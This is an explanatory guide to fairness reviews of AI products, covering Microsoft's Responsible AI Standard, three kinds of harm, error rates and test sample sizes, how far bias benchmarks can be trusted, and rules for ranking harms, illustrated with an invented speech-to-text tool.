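# Fairness review of AI products: deciding which harms to address first, and whether to fix, limit or disclose them

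## What a fairness review decides

In a fairness review, a product's maker checks, before and after release, whether the product harms some groups of people more than others, and decides what to do about it. Each review covers one product in one use and ends in a decision to release the product as it stands, change it, restrict it, warn people about it or withhold it.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) makes fairness review part of a wider review of artificial intelligence (AI) products that also covers safety, privacy and human oversight. A product team first completes an impact assessment, a written account of whom the system will affect and how, usually while the team is still deciding what the product is for. Named reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team reviews it again at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use (a use for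 which it designs and tests the product), and before each new release stage, such as the move from a small preview to general sale.

Product managers and engineers write most of the impact assessment. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) tells them to hold at least one session for each exercise and to invite colleagues with different expertise. User researchers and subject specialists help identify groups the product may serve badly, and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard recommends asking members of those groups as well. Lawyers join when improving results for one group seems to worsen performance elsewhere. A central Office of Responsible AI handles the cases with the highest stakes, which the company calls Sensitive Uses. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) applies that label when a foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal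 status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A council of senior executives, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, sits above the office.

### More harms than a team can remove

A fairness review can easily find more problems than the team can fix, partly because there are so many groups to test. Microsoft asks teams to consider groups that share one characteristic, such as age, and groups that share a combination, such as older women. Four age bands, three gender categories and five regional accents make 12 groups if a tester takes each factor separately, and 60 if the tester combines all three. Each of the 60 needs enough test data for a reliable error rate.

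The data often do not exist. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry had error rates nearly twice as high for some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft (2022), in the blog post that introduced the Standard, admitted that its testing before release had not properly accounted for how differently people speak. The company brought in a sociolinguist, a specialist in how speech varies between social groups, and began collecting more recordings. It then had to work out how to gather speech from these communities in a way they would find respectful. This work is slow, and a team that discovers the problem a month before launch will not finish it in time.

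The available methods are also limited. Microsoft acknowledges in the Standard that engineers have better tools for shrinking differences in error rates than for stopping a system from producing stereotypes. Even with good tools, a change that helps one group may lower performance overall, and the company admits that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs". *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an open-source toolkit for measuring gaps between groups, argues that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair, because some sources of unfairness lie in society and some in the technology. Practitioners can still assess the harms, compare remedies and choose among trade-offs, and sometimes the right advice will be not to deploy the system.

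The team also has commercial deadlines, so it has to decide which harms to address first. Teams usually rank harms by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is for one person, how many people it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. All three fairness goals in the Standard open with an instruction to "identify and prioritize" the groups at risk, but none includes a formula for doing so. The order is therefore a judgement that the team and its reviewers have to defend.

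### Three kinds of harm

The three fairness goals, numbered F1 to F3, correspond to three kinds of harm.

A product causes quality-of-service harm when it works worse for one group than for another. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a computer-vision system that makes more errors on images of women with darker skin than of men with lighter skin. Goal F1 covers users and anyone else the system affects. Before testing, the team writes down its release criteria, which are the lowest performance it will accept for any group and the largest gap it will accept between groups.

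Allocation harm occurs when a product leads to one group getting fewer jobs, loans, treatments or other goods. The example in *Fairlearn* is a system that recommends patients for a programme of extra care and selects Black patients less often than white patients of similar health. Goal F2 applies where a system's output directly affects who gets what in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. The team compares the rates at which groups receive the good and sets a maximum difference between them, but no minimum rate for any group. A product can miss that target even if nobody can identify a decision that was plainly wrong. The team must then document any "justifiable factors" that account for the remaining difference.

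Representational harm occurs when a system's output itself stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. An image generator that drew only men when asked for a surgeon would cause this harm even if no one lost a job or received a worse picture as a result. Goal F3 applies to systems that describe or depict people, cultures or society. Microsoft requires teams to plan an evaluation of the risk, carry it out and try to reduce any harm they find, but it sets no minimum score or maximum gap for release. That fits the company's admission about weaker methods. It also makes harms harder to rank, because a team may have to weigh a measured gap in error rates against a worrying set of pictures for which it has only a qualitative argument.

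The kinds of harm overlap. Poor transcription is a quality-of-service harm for the person who has to read it, and it becomes an allocation harm when someone uses the transcript to decide who gets a job.

### False positives and false negatives

Many systems give a yes-or-no answer, and they can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a yes where the correct answer was no. A false negative is a no where the correct answer was yes. The false positive rate is the share of all true noes that the system wrongly marks as yes:

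$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{false positives} + \text{true negatives}}$$

The false negative rate is the matching share of all true yeses:

$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{false negatives}}{\text{false negatives} + \text{true positives}}$$

Developers can usually trade one error for the other by moving the threshold at which the system answers yes. A team at Microsoft did this while testing MAI-Image-1, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The team found that the model might draw children when the request only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline", so they made the safety filter more sensitive. The filter then blocked more pictures, including some harmless ones. The team accepted these false positives because they thought letting a harmful picture through was worse where child safety was at stake.

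A fairness review needs to distinguish false positives from false negatives because a single error rate can hide which group is harmed by which kind of error. Suppose a face-recognition lock on an office door makes errors in ten of every hundred attempts for each of two groups. If all the errors in one group are employees locked out (false negatives), and all the errors in the other are strangers let in (false positives), the error rates are the same but the harms differ. Microsoft therefore has its teams write down the predictable false positives and false negatives for each intended use, and how each would affect the people involved.

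### Four responses

Once a team knows about a harm, it can fix it, limit it, disclose it, or withhold the product or feature that causes it. The changes Microsoft announced alongside the Standard in 2022 include an example of each.

Fixing a harm means changing the system so that the gap shrinks. The new speech recordings were an attempt to do this, but the announcement contains no figure for how far the gap had narrowed.

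Limiting a product leaves the underlying fault in place but narrows where, for whom or on what terms the product acts. The company restricted its facial recognition services to customers and partners it manages directly, and to uses it had approved beforehand. It modelled these controls on ones it had built to prevent impersonation with a synthetic-voice product, but they can also limit the harm from a fault that affects some groups more than others.

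Disclosing means telling buyers, users or affected people about a known fault. Microsoft does this for its platform services in documents called Transparency Notes. Under goal F1, customer information must cover any group for which performance may fall below the minimum and any gap that may exceed the maximum.

Withholding a product means not releasing it, or withdrawing it, for a given use. Microsoft retired the feature of its Azure Face service that inferred people's emotions from their faces, and said it would not offer open-ended access to such technology. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and demographic groups, and privacy concerns.

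A team can combine these responses. Under F1, it first reworks the design, then looks for factors such as background noise that may explain the differences that remain, and then publishes those differences. A product can therefore fail its own release criteria for some group and still go on sale, as long as the team tells customers. The rule is stricter when evidence shows that a product is unfit for an intended use altogether. Microsoft then tells the team to close the gap, to drop the use from its customer materials and alert existing customers, or to discontinue the system. The harm the team still expects after all its measures is the remaining harm, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

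### Microsoft's Standard and the volume of reviews

Microsoft launched the first version of the Standard internally in the autumn of 2019. A group of researchers, engineers and policy specialists spent a year on the second, which the company released to the public in June 2022. That version turns six broad principles, including fairness, into 17 goals. It specifies the systems or conditions each goal applies to and, for most goals, lists requirements.

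The technology then changed faster than the Standard, so in 2023 the company added requirements for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In 2024 and 2025 it issued separate guidance on newer capabilities, including persistent memory and agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Over the following year, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild the Standard itself.

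The rebuilt Standard has a chapter for each of two roles. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft makes, with separate requirements for models, platforms that customers build on, and finished applications. The Deployer Chapter, which is new to the Standard, covers applications that Microsoft takes from other companies and provides to its own staff or the public. The Standard's core requirements always apply, while its scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations with a chatbot. Microsoft explains in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), its announcement of that year's transparency report, that the scenario requirements can change as capabilities and risks change.

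Microsoft has described this new structure but has not released the text. Its public web page *Principles and approach* directs readers to the Standard without naming a version. Version 2 remains the latest version that outsiders can read in full, so they cannot check whether goals F1 to F3 are still worded as they were in 2022.

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or almost 50 generative AI reviews a week. The Sensitive Uses team has handled just over 1,900 submissions since 2019, about a quarter of them in that year. Nearly 30% of the year's cases were systems custom-built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. To handle the volume of generative AI releases, Microsoft has employees answer a short set of factual questions,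 and an automatic process then assigns each product the requirements that match its level of risk.

These counts cover all kinds of risk, so they measure reviewers' workload rather than the number of fairness faults. Teams have to divide their attention between fairness and the other risks. For MAI-Image-1 and its successor, the development teams focused on violence, nudity and child safety. They did not focus on stereotyped pictures of people, the obvious concern under goal F3, although Microsoft has separately added tests of "fair representation of people" to its internal benchmarks.

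### One product, three uses

An invented company, used here as an example, sells a speech-to-text tool. Offices use it to caption live meetings, clinics use it to turn conversations between doctors and patients into notes for the medical record, and employers use it to transcribe recorded job interviews for a program that scores the candidates. Before release, the company's review team finds that the tool makes more mistakes with some accents than with others. The fault is the same in all three uses, but a colleague in a meeting can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, while a job candidate may never see the transcript.

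## Writing down the uses, the people affected and the size of each gap

A team cannot rank harms until it knows what people will do with the product, whom it will affect, and how much worse it works for some of them than for others. The team can record the uses and the people affected on a form after a few meetings, but it has to run tests to measure the size of each gap.

### Sorting the uses

Microsoft's Impact Assessment Guide has a team list every use it can think of, however outlandish, and then sort them into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. Unsupported uses are ones the team can foresee but has not designed or tested the product for, along with any it advises customers to avoid. Misuses include honest mistakes in operating the product as well as deliberate abuse.

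The Guide works through the example of an imaginary system that predicts how long each hospital patient will stay. Its makers trained it on one hospital's records of medical histories, types of surgery, lengths of stay and staffing. They designed it to help ward staff allocate beds to surgery patients in the recovery wing and to help administrators schedule nurses' shifts. The makers also foresee that staff might turn patients away when the system predicts a busy period, and that insurers might refuse to pay for days beyond the predicted stay. They haven't tested the system for either of these uses, so both are unsupported. Hacking into the system to change the nurses' shifts would be a misuse.

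An intended use states who uses the product, for what purpose and where. For example, recognising a face from a scan is a feature, while opening an office door to staff and greeting a guest in a hotel lobby are two intended uses of that feature. The Guide tells teams to write separate entries for uses with different tasks or goals, because the harms will probably differ too. It also tells them to group similar users who do similar work in similar places.

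The hypothetical speech-to-text tool needs three entries, for meeting captions, clinic notes and interview scoring. The interview scoring entry would list recruiters as the users, scoring candidates as the purpose and a hiring department as the setting. If a manager searched old meeting captions for evidence in a disciplinary case, that would be an unsupported use. Listing a use as unsupported does not prevent it, and a company could cut its testing costs by giving that label to a use that is awkward but likely. Reviewers should therefore ask how likely each unsupported use is.

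### Who bears the effects

For each intended use, the team lists the people the product affects. Microsoft separates direct stakeholders, who interact with the system or are the subject of its predictions, from indirect ones, such as bystanders, relatives and whole communities. Which category a person goes in matters little, but the Guide asks for at least one entry in each so that the team thinks beyond its customers.

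In the hospital example, one team member proposes listing patients as the system's users. A colleague objects that nurses and administrators operate it, while patients are the people it makes predictions about. The team then lists emergency and scheduled surgery patients separately, because in an emergency the model has less medical history to use and the staff are under more stress. The team leaves out past patients, whose anonymised records trained the system, because it can no longer affect them. When the speech-to-text tool transcribes interviews, the recruiter is the user, but the candidate has the most to lose.

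From this list, the hospital team identifies its main fairness problem. Patients on low incomes may have left hospital early because they could not afford to stay. A model trained on their records may predict short stays for similar patients even when they are seriously ill, and they could be denied a bed as a result. An ordinary accuracy test could miss this harm because the records show how long patients stayed, not how long they needed to stay. If poorer patients keep leaving early, the predictions will still match what happens. The team treats this as an allocation problem. It plans to compare the predictions and bed allocations for low-income patients with those for other patients, and to reconsider the design if they differ.

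Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a definition that helps to decide what such a comparison should hold constant. They separate the factors that can justify different treatment from those that cannot, and write the requirement as

$$F^h(\cdot \mid s, d) = F^h(\cdot \mid s', d)$$

Here $h$ is the system, $d$ is a person's need, merit or other valid claim, and $s$ and $s'$ are two groups. $F^h$ is the distribution of benefits or harms that $h$ produces. This distribution should be the same in both groups among people with an equal claim. In the hospital, $d$ would be medical need and $s$ would be income, so the team should compare richer and poorer patients who are equally ill. The main difficulty is finding a measure of need that does not itself depend on what patients could afford.

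The team also checks every use and misuse against the three triggers for a Sensitive Use: legal status or life opportunities, injury, and human rights. The Impact Assessment Template that Microsoft (2022) published alongside the Guide applies the first trigger to access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare, and to the terms on which people get these things, so a loan at a worse interest rate counts as well as a refusal. For the injury trigger, significant harm to one person is enough.

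If any answer is "yes", the team must report the use to the Office of Responsible AI. The hospital team decided that all the uses on its list were sensitive, including shift scheduling. For the speech-to-text tool, clinic notes and interview scoring each meet a trigger, but captions for an ordinary meeting probably do not.

### Choosing the groups and involving them

In Microsoft's template, the team lists, for each fairness goal, which affected people are at risk, which demographic groups among them it will prioritize, and how each group might be harmed. The answers depend on where the product will be sold and in which languages. For example, a speech tool needs a different list of accents in Scotland than in Singapore.

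Equality law offers a starting list. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook written mainly for British civil servants, lists the characteristics that the UK's Equality Act protects: age, disability, race (including nationality and ethnic or national origin), religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, and pregnancy or maternity. The European Convention on Human Rights adds language, political opinion, property and birth, among others. The UK list does not name income or accent, although accent is often linked to national origin. A hospital team that tested only the groups on that list, or only those for which it already had data, would not have tested its low-income patients.

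Affected people can help fill such holes. The Australian Government's *Fairness* guidance on AI recommends consulting affected communities, asking diverse users to try the system, and bringing in specialists in accessibility and inclusion. These methods let people comment on a test that somebody else designed. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people with no AI training can design the test themselves.

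The researchers recruited 18 people through a university's notices and social media. Each spent about 95 minutes with a model that sorted loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. Participants first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight standard fairness measures with illustrated cards, and participants used a prototype to choose whom to protect, what to compare and how much unfairness to accept. When the prototype didn't support a participant's idea, a researcher programmed it on the spot.

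The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied a standard measure unchanged, and only two of those concerned age or gender. Another 18 criteria dealt with how the model reached its decisions, such as whether it used gender at all, which comparing outcomes would not necessarily show. Thirteen of the 18 participants wanted to protect groups that the law does not, such as applicants with more than two dependants. One wanted to protect both under-25s and over-65s, whereas AI experts working on credit typically protect only the young. Most participants would accept unfairness of between 0 and 20% on their chosen measure.

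The participants were few, with an average age of 31, and considered only one kind of decision. Their groups and thresholds are no guide for a clinic or a job interview. A review team can still copy the procedure. The sessions took roughly 30 hours in total, and someone also has to prepare the materials and write the code. Luo and colleagues did not test whether a model built to these criteria would treat people better.

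### Setting release criteria and measuring each group

The release criteria the team writes before testing need both a performance limit and a gap limit. With only a performance limit of 12%, a tool with error rates of 1% for one group and 11% for another would pass, although the second group's error rate is 11 times as high. With only a gap limit, a tool with error rates of 40% and 41% would pass, although it would be useless to both groups.

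Microsoft's Standard calls for a similar record when a team shows that a product is fit for its purpose: a short definition of the problem, the performance measures and the release criteria for each measure. The Australian guidance also includes measurable acceptance criteria, and a plan to repair the system, intervene or safely switch it off if it misses them. Neither document gives numerical values for these criteria. Luo and colleagues note that fairness thresholds have no common standard, though many practitioners accept a ratio of at least 0.8 when they compare the rates at which two groups get a favourable result. Whether a product meets a threshold can depend on whether the team measures the gap as a ratio or a difference. If a program shortlists 3% of one group and 2% of another, the difference is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.67, which is below 0.8.

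Speech-to-text developers usually measure errors with the word error rate. They compare the tool's output with a correct transcript and count the words it replaced, left out or added:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{replaced} + \text{left out} + \text{added}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

Suppose the team behind the invented tool sets a maximum word error rate of 12% for any group and a maximum gap of 3 percentage points between groups. Its tests find 8% for speakers with accent A and 16% for speakers with accent B. All the tool's figures are invented. The tool fails both criteria, because accent B is 4 points over the limit and the gap of 8 points is 5 points too wide. Cutting accent B's error rate to 12% would meet the first criterion but leave a gap of 4 points, so if accent A stays at 8%, accent B has to come down to 11%. Making accent A worse would not help the tool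 pass, because narrowing the gap enough would raise A's error rate to at least 13% and leave B's at 16%, both over the 12% limit.

A single average would have hidden the problem. If nine-tenths of the words in the test came from speakers with accent A, the overall error rate would be 8.8%, well below the limit. Averages can also hide a problem that affects people with a particular combination of traits. The following table shows a separate invented test in which each of the four inner groups supplied the same number of words.

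| | Younger speakers | Older speakers | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Women | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| Men and women | 9% | 11% | 10% |

Error rates for men and women differ by 2 points, as do those for younger and older speakers. Every group defined by a single trait has an error rate below 12%. A team that checked only those groups would release the tool, even though the error rate for older women is 14%, 6 points higher than for older men.

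The test conditions should resemble the intended use. Microsoft's Guide warns that speech-to-text works poorly when several people near the user are talking, and gives the example of a transcription system that fails in a noisy emergency admissions area. It also describes an infrared-camera login system that fails five times as often at weekends, when the light is different. The team should therefore test the invented tool on meeting recordings with interruptions, consultations full of drug names, and interviews recorded on candidates' own phones. It should also match the conditions across groups. If it records accent A in a studio and accent B over the phone, part of the gap will come from the microphones.

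### How many cases a test needs

A measured error rate is an estimate, and a small test gives a poor one. For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, the usual 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Five errors in 50 cases is an error rate of 10%. The margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 50}$, or about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. With 500 errors in 5,000 cases, the rate is still 10%, but the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points, because a hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise. If the limit is 12%, the large test is enough to conclude that the product passes, but the small one is not.

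The margin of 8 points is itself rough, because it is based on only five errors. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that this kind of approximation needs at least ten cases of each outcome. The Wilson interval, a formula that is more accurate for small counts, gives a range of about 4% to 21%.

A gap is harder to measure precisely than a single error rate, because both groups' rates are uncertain. If the tool's error rates of 8% and 16% came from 50 cases per group, the 8-point gap would have a margin of error of nearly 13 points, and there might be no real gap. With 5,000 cases per group, the margin would be about 1.3 points, and the tool would clearly fail. When both groups have error rates near 10%, measuring the gap to within 3 points takes about 770 cases from each. To do this for the 60 combinations of age, gender and accent described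 earlier, the team would need about 46,000 cases.

A speech tool needs an even larger sample, because the formula assumes independent cases and words from the same speaker are not independent. Five thousand words from five people are weak evidence of how the tool performs for others with their accent, so the team should count speakers as well as words.

It should also decide beforehand how to treat an unclear result. A cautious rule is to pass a group only if the whole range lies within the limit, so that no group passes because of a lack of data. Where more data can't be collected, the Australian guidance suggests user testing, expert review and talks with affected communities. These can reveal a serious fault that affects a small group, but they can't show that a gap is below 3 points.

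### Whether bias benchmarks can replace realistic tests

All this testing takes a lot of work. A team that builds on a language model can save effort by relying on the model's scores on a bias benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a fixed scoring method. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering). A typical item has a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, followed by the question of who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage, and a model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype.

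Lum and colleagues tested whether scores of this kind predict bias in more ordinary work. They studied the link between gender and 40 occupations in seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families. Their "trick tests" used artificial sentences. In one set, the model had to identify which of two workers a pronoun referred to. Another set measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation. The researchers applied the same three measures of bias to both kinds of task.

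Picking the least biased model by its trick-test scores worked no better than picking at random. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one did best on all three trick tests but in only two of the nine realistic comparisons, where chance alone would give three. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories was a poor guide to language exercises. The study covers one type of bias in models that are now old, and the researchers wrote the realistic prompts themselves instead of taking them from users.

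In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They argued that earlier studies had found weak links partly because those studies measured bias differently before and after adapting a model to a task. Using one measure throughout, they compared the occupations that four models associated with men and women, first when the models predicted plain text and then when they were instructed to answer a multiple-choice question. The two patterns were almost identical, with a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model (1 would be a perfect match). For other traits, the correlation ranged from very strong for age (at least 0.98) to moderate for nationality (at least 0.42).

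Bias can therefore persist when the instructions change. But both parts of the experiment used benchmark sentences, so it does not show that a benchmark predicts what happens in a story or a hiring decision. A high correlation also does not measure the size of the bias. In the largest Llama model, average bias fell from about 22% to 10% with instructions, while the pattern across occupations stayed much the same. Release criteria limit the size of the bias, so the team would still have to measure it again.

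The setting of a hiring test can affect how much bias a model shows. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave commercial and open models real résumés and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. In a simple test, with an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then kept that instruction but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%. The differences favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, so a team that looked only for the opposite pattern would have missed them. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either, because their explanations sounded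 neutral.

A realistic test also needs a control. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested AI on summarising résumés and ranking applicants, two tasks that hiring departments give it. Changing an applicant's suggested race produced meaningful differences in the summaries more often than changing the gender did. In ranking, however, some models reacted about as strongly to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones. A team that altered only the names might mistake this general instability for a response to race. Candidates can lose out in both cases, but the remedies may differ.

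What the bias benchmarks measure is also in doubt. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Bias benchmarks often agreed only weakly. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests, perhaps because a model that reasons badly may also answer BBQ questions wrongly. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure in recent commercial releases. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BBQ's questions about combinations of traits have been studied comparatively little.

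Desai and colleagues also found that gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for the same trait from different benchmarks. The design of the test seemed to matter more than the group it was about. They caution that weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, since "bias" may cover several separate things. Either way, a review team cannot use one bias score in place of the others.

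Artificial tests can work when someone has checked them against real text. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong correlations between bias scores from artificial templates and scores from real text for five types of named entity. The main audit used the templates to study politicians, companies and countries. This is good evidence for those subjects, but it does not cover how a product treats its users or job applicants.

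Some benchmark papers state this limit. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests AI agents on invented hiring, lending and medical triage cases, which one practitioner per field reviewed. The paper says it has not established that a gap in these cases would appear in real ones. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) recommends using its scores to compare models, not as absolute values, but a release criterion is an absolute value. A team can use benchmarks to reject a poor model early or to notice that an update has made things worse, but a good score is not a reason to skip testing in the intended use.

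### Models with open-ended uses

The maker of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it. For technology that customers build on, Microsoft's Guide suggests choosing one or a few example uses and identifying the people affected and the possible harms for each. The choice of examples matters a great deal if bias in one writing task is a poor predictor of bias in another, as Lum and colleagues found. They call for more public data on real usage so that researchers can take prompts from it.

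A company with an earlier version of the model, or a limited preview, can draw users' requests at random, remove personal details, and sort them by task. It then tests the most common tasks and every task that meets a sensitive-use trigger. A random sample will miss many sensitive requests. If one request in 1,000 concerns hiring, for example, a sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten. The team therefore has to search for such requests and sample them at a higher rate. For each chosen request, it can write versions that differ only in the person's apparent group, run each version several times, and compare the answers.

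Before anyone has used a product, a team can generate test questions. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a method for producing realistic, open-ended questions that bring out biased answers. It argues that multiple-choice tests have too little variety and that their fixed answers cannot capture the complexity of real exchanges. The method can help a team find harms, but its failure rate will not show how often ordinary users meet them, because it looks for questions that produce biased answers.

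Usage records underrepresent people whom a product serves badly, because they tend to stop using it. Speakers with accent B may hardly appear in the logs of a tool that never transcribed them accurately, so the team still has to recruit testers from outside its customer base. It also has to revisit the list of uses. If the logs show that many managers are searching captions for disciplinary evidence, the company must either test the tool for that purpose or try to prevent that use.

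## Ranking the harms

Once a review team has tested its product, two reasonable ranking rules can put the same list of harms in opposite orders.

Suppose doctors use the hypothetical speech-to-text tool to write clinic notes in 200,000 consultations a year, each with a different patient who speaks with accent B. (All the figures are invented.) Every patient's notes need extra corrections, which take a few minutes of the appointment. The tool turns 5,000 patients' names into insults or obscenities. In 0.05% of consultations, or 100 a year, it writes down the wrong drug or dose and nobody notices before the patient takes it. All three faults are much less common for patients with accent A.

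### Severity before likelihood

One widely used rule comes from the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles are not legally binding, but they apply to companies of every size and sector. A company should address all the harm it does to people's rights. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot do this all at once should start with the most severe harms and those that a delay would make impossible to put right.

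Severity here depends on scale (how serious the harm is for each person affected), scope (how many people it affects) and "irremediable character" (how hard it is to reverse). A company has remedied a harm only if the people affected are at least as well off as they were before it. Compensation counts as a remedy only to the extent that it achieves this.

The United Nations' official guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), puts severity ahead of probability, whereas ordinary risk management gives the two about equal attention. Under the guide, a low probability alone does not justify putting off work on a severe harm. Delay can also make a harm more severe. If a company takes too long to deal with an unfair dismissal, for example, the worker may have to move away to find another job, which makes reinstatement harder.

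The missed drug errors come first under this rule because some of those patients could suffer permanent injury. However, a harm needs only one of the three characteristics to count as severe, so someone could argue that the corrections qualify on reach alone. The guide has no formula for weighing 200,000 small harms against 100 large ones. It does name damage to life and health as an obvious case of severe harm, and it treats severity as relative to the other harms on the company's list. Those two points are enough to rank the drug errors first here, but they would not decide a closer case.

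A sensible rule for putting irreversible harms first covers only those that are also grave. Even the minutes that patients lose to corrections are irreversible, so a rule that covered every irreversible harm would put almost everything first. The demeaning names are partly reversible. A clinic can correct its own record, but the longer it waits, the more referral letters and hospital systems will contain the insult.

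Under the principles, a company addresses the most severe harms first but is still expected to work through the rest of the list. The ranking is based on risks to people rather than risks to the company, so a harm does not move down because the people who suffer it are unlikely to sue.

### Likelihood, resources and distribution

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives likelihood a larger role. In *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, it advises organisations to prioritise risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". Organisations can estimate likelihood from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

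Likelihood is easy to misread when a product has many users. Each patient has only a one in 2,000 chance of suffering a missed drug error, but the clinics should still expect about 100 cases a year. A team can prevent this misreading by stating likelihood as the expected number of cases a year in the intended use.

Testing also measures rare harms least reliably. A test of 5,000 consultations would contain two or three missed drug errors on average, but about one test in 12 would contain none. A team whose test contained none might record the harm as "not observed" and rank it last. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), another chapter of the framework, cautions that a risk that cannot be measured properly is not necessarily high or low. Because the probability of a rare harm is often the least reliable number in the ranking, it should not move a grave harm down the list. This practical argument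 for the United Nations' position on likelihood holds whatever one thinks of the ethics.

NIST's third factor, resources, is useful for planning work but risky in a ranking. If the team can correct the names in a week, it makes sense to do so while the harder work goes on. But if harms rank lower when nobody knows how to fix them, a serious harm will end up at the bottom. It is safer to rank the harms first and list the available remedies in a separate column. When a harm near the top has no remedy, the team may have to limit or withhold the product.

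Truong and colleagues recommend at least three factors for deciding which fairness concerns to measure first: how prevalent a harm is, how severe it is, and how it is distributed across populations. They suggest that in a medical system, biases that could lead to misdiagnosis in under-served communities might come before differences in answer style. The same factors can help a team decide what to work on first, though the paper has no formula for combining them.

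The distribution of a harm can show that one group faces a much higher risk, which neither a total nor a severity rating shows. Suppose that 60 of the 100 missed drug errors affect patients over 75, who take more medicines but make up a tenth of the 200,000. Their rate is 60 in 20,000, or 0.3%, compared with 40 in 180,000, or about 0.02%, for everyone else. Older patients with accent B are therefore more than 13 times as likely to be harmed as younger ones, and the average of 0.05% describes neither group. Under the United Nations guide, companies should also consider whether delay would hurt vulnerable groups disproportionately. In this example it would, so the team should look at older patients' prescriptions first when it starts work on the drug errors.

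### Adding up points

Another approach is to score every harm. Twitter, now X, tried this publicly in 2021, when it ran a competition for outsiders to find harms caused by its image-cropping software. The software relied on a saliency model, which predicts the part of an image people will look at first. In May of that year, the company had found gender and racial biases in the model and had begun to move away from it. For the competition, Twitter released the model, the cropping code and the scoring rubric. Entries had to combine numbers with qualitative evidence.

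Tech Brew (2021) reported that the rubric covered the type of harm (such as stereotyping or psychological harm), the damage it did and the number of users it affected. Intentional and unintentional harms had separate point values. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's work on machine-learning ethics, told the publication that building the rubric was the hardest part of the project. Researchers had produced many taxonomies of harm, but Chowdhury's team found very little that divided harms into separate items and gave each a value.

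Twitter's rubric is useful mainly as an early example of a company writing down its scale before it saw the results. A competition needs a single score per entry to pick winners, but a review team can leave two harms tied or report that it could not agree on their order.

In the simplest points system, each harm gets a weight for how bad it is for each person affected, and its score is that weight multiplied by the number of people affected. For example, the team working on clinic notes might give a correction a weight of 1, a demeaning name 10 and a missed drug error 100.

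| Harm | Patients a year | Weight | Points | Rank by points | Rank with grave, irreversible harm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra corrections | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Demeaning names | 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Missed drug errors | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3 | 1 |

The drug errors rank last by points, with a twentieth of the corrections' score. On the same facts, they rank first if the team starts with grave and irreversible harm.

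The result by points depends heavily on the weight of 100. If $w$ is the weight of a missed drug error, the drug errors overtake the corrections only when

$$100 \times w > 200{,}000, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 2{,}000$$

Missed drug errors therefore rank first by points only if one of them outweighs more than 2,000 corrections. By choosing a weight of 100, the team has judged that 101 patients who each lose a few minutes are together worse off than one patient who takes the wrong drug. That judgment is easy to miss in a column of round numbers, but few doctors would agree with it if asked directly.

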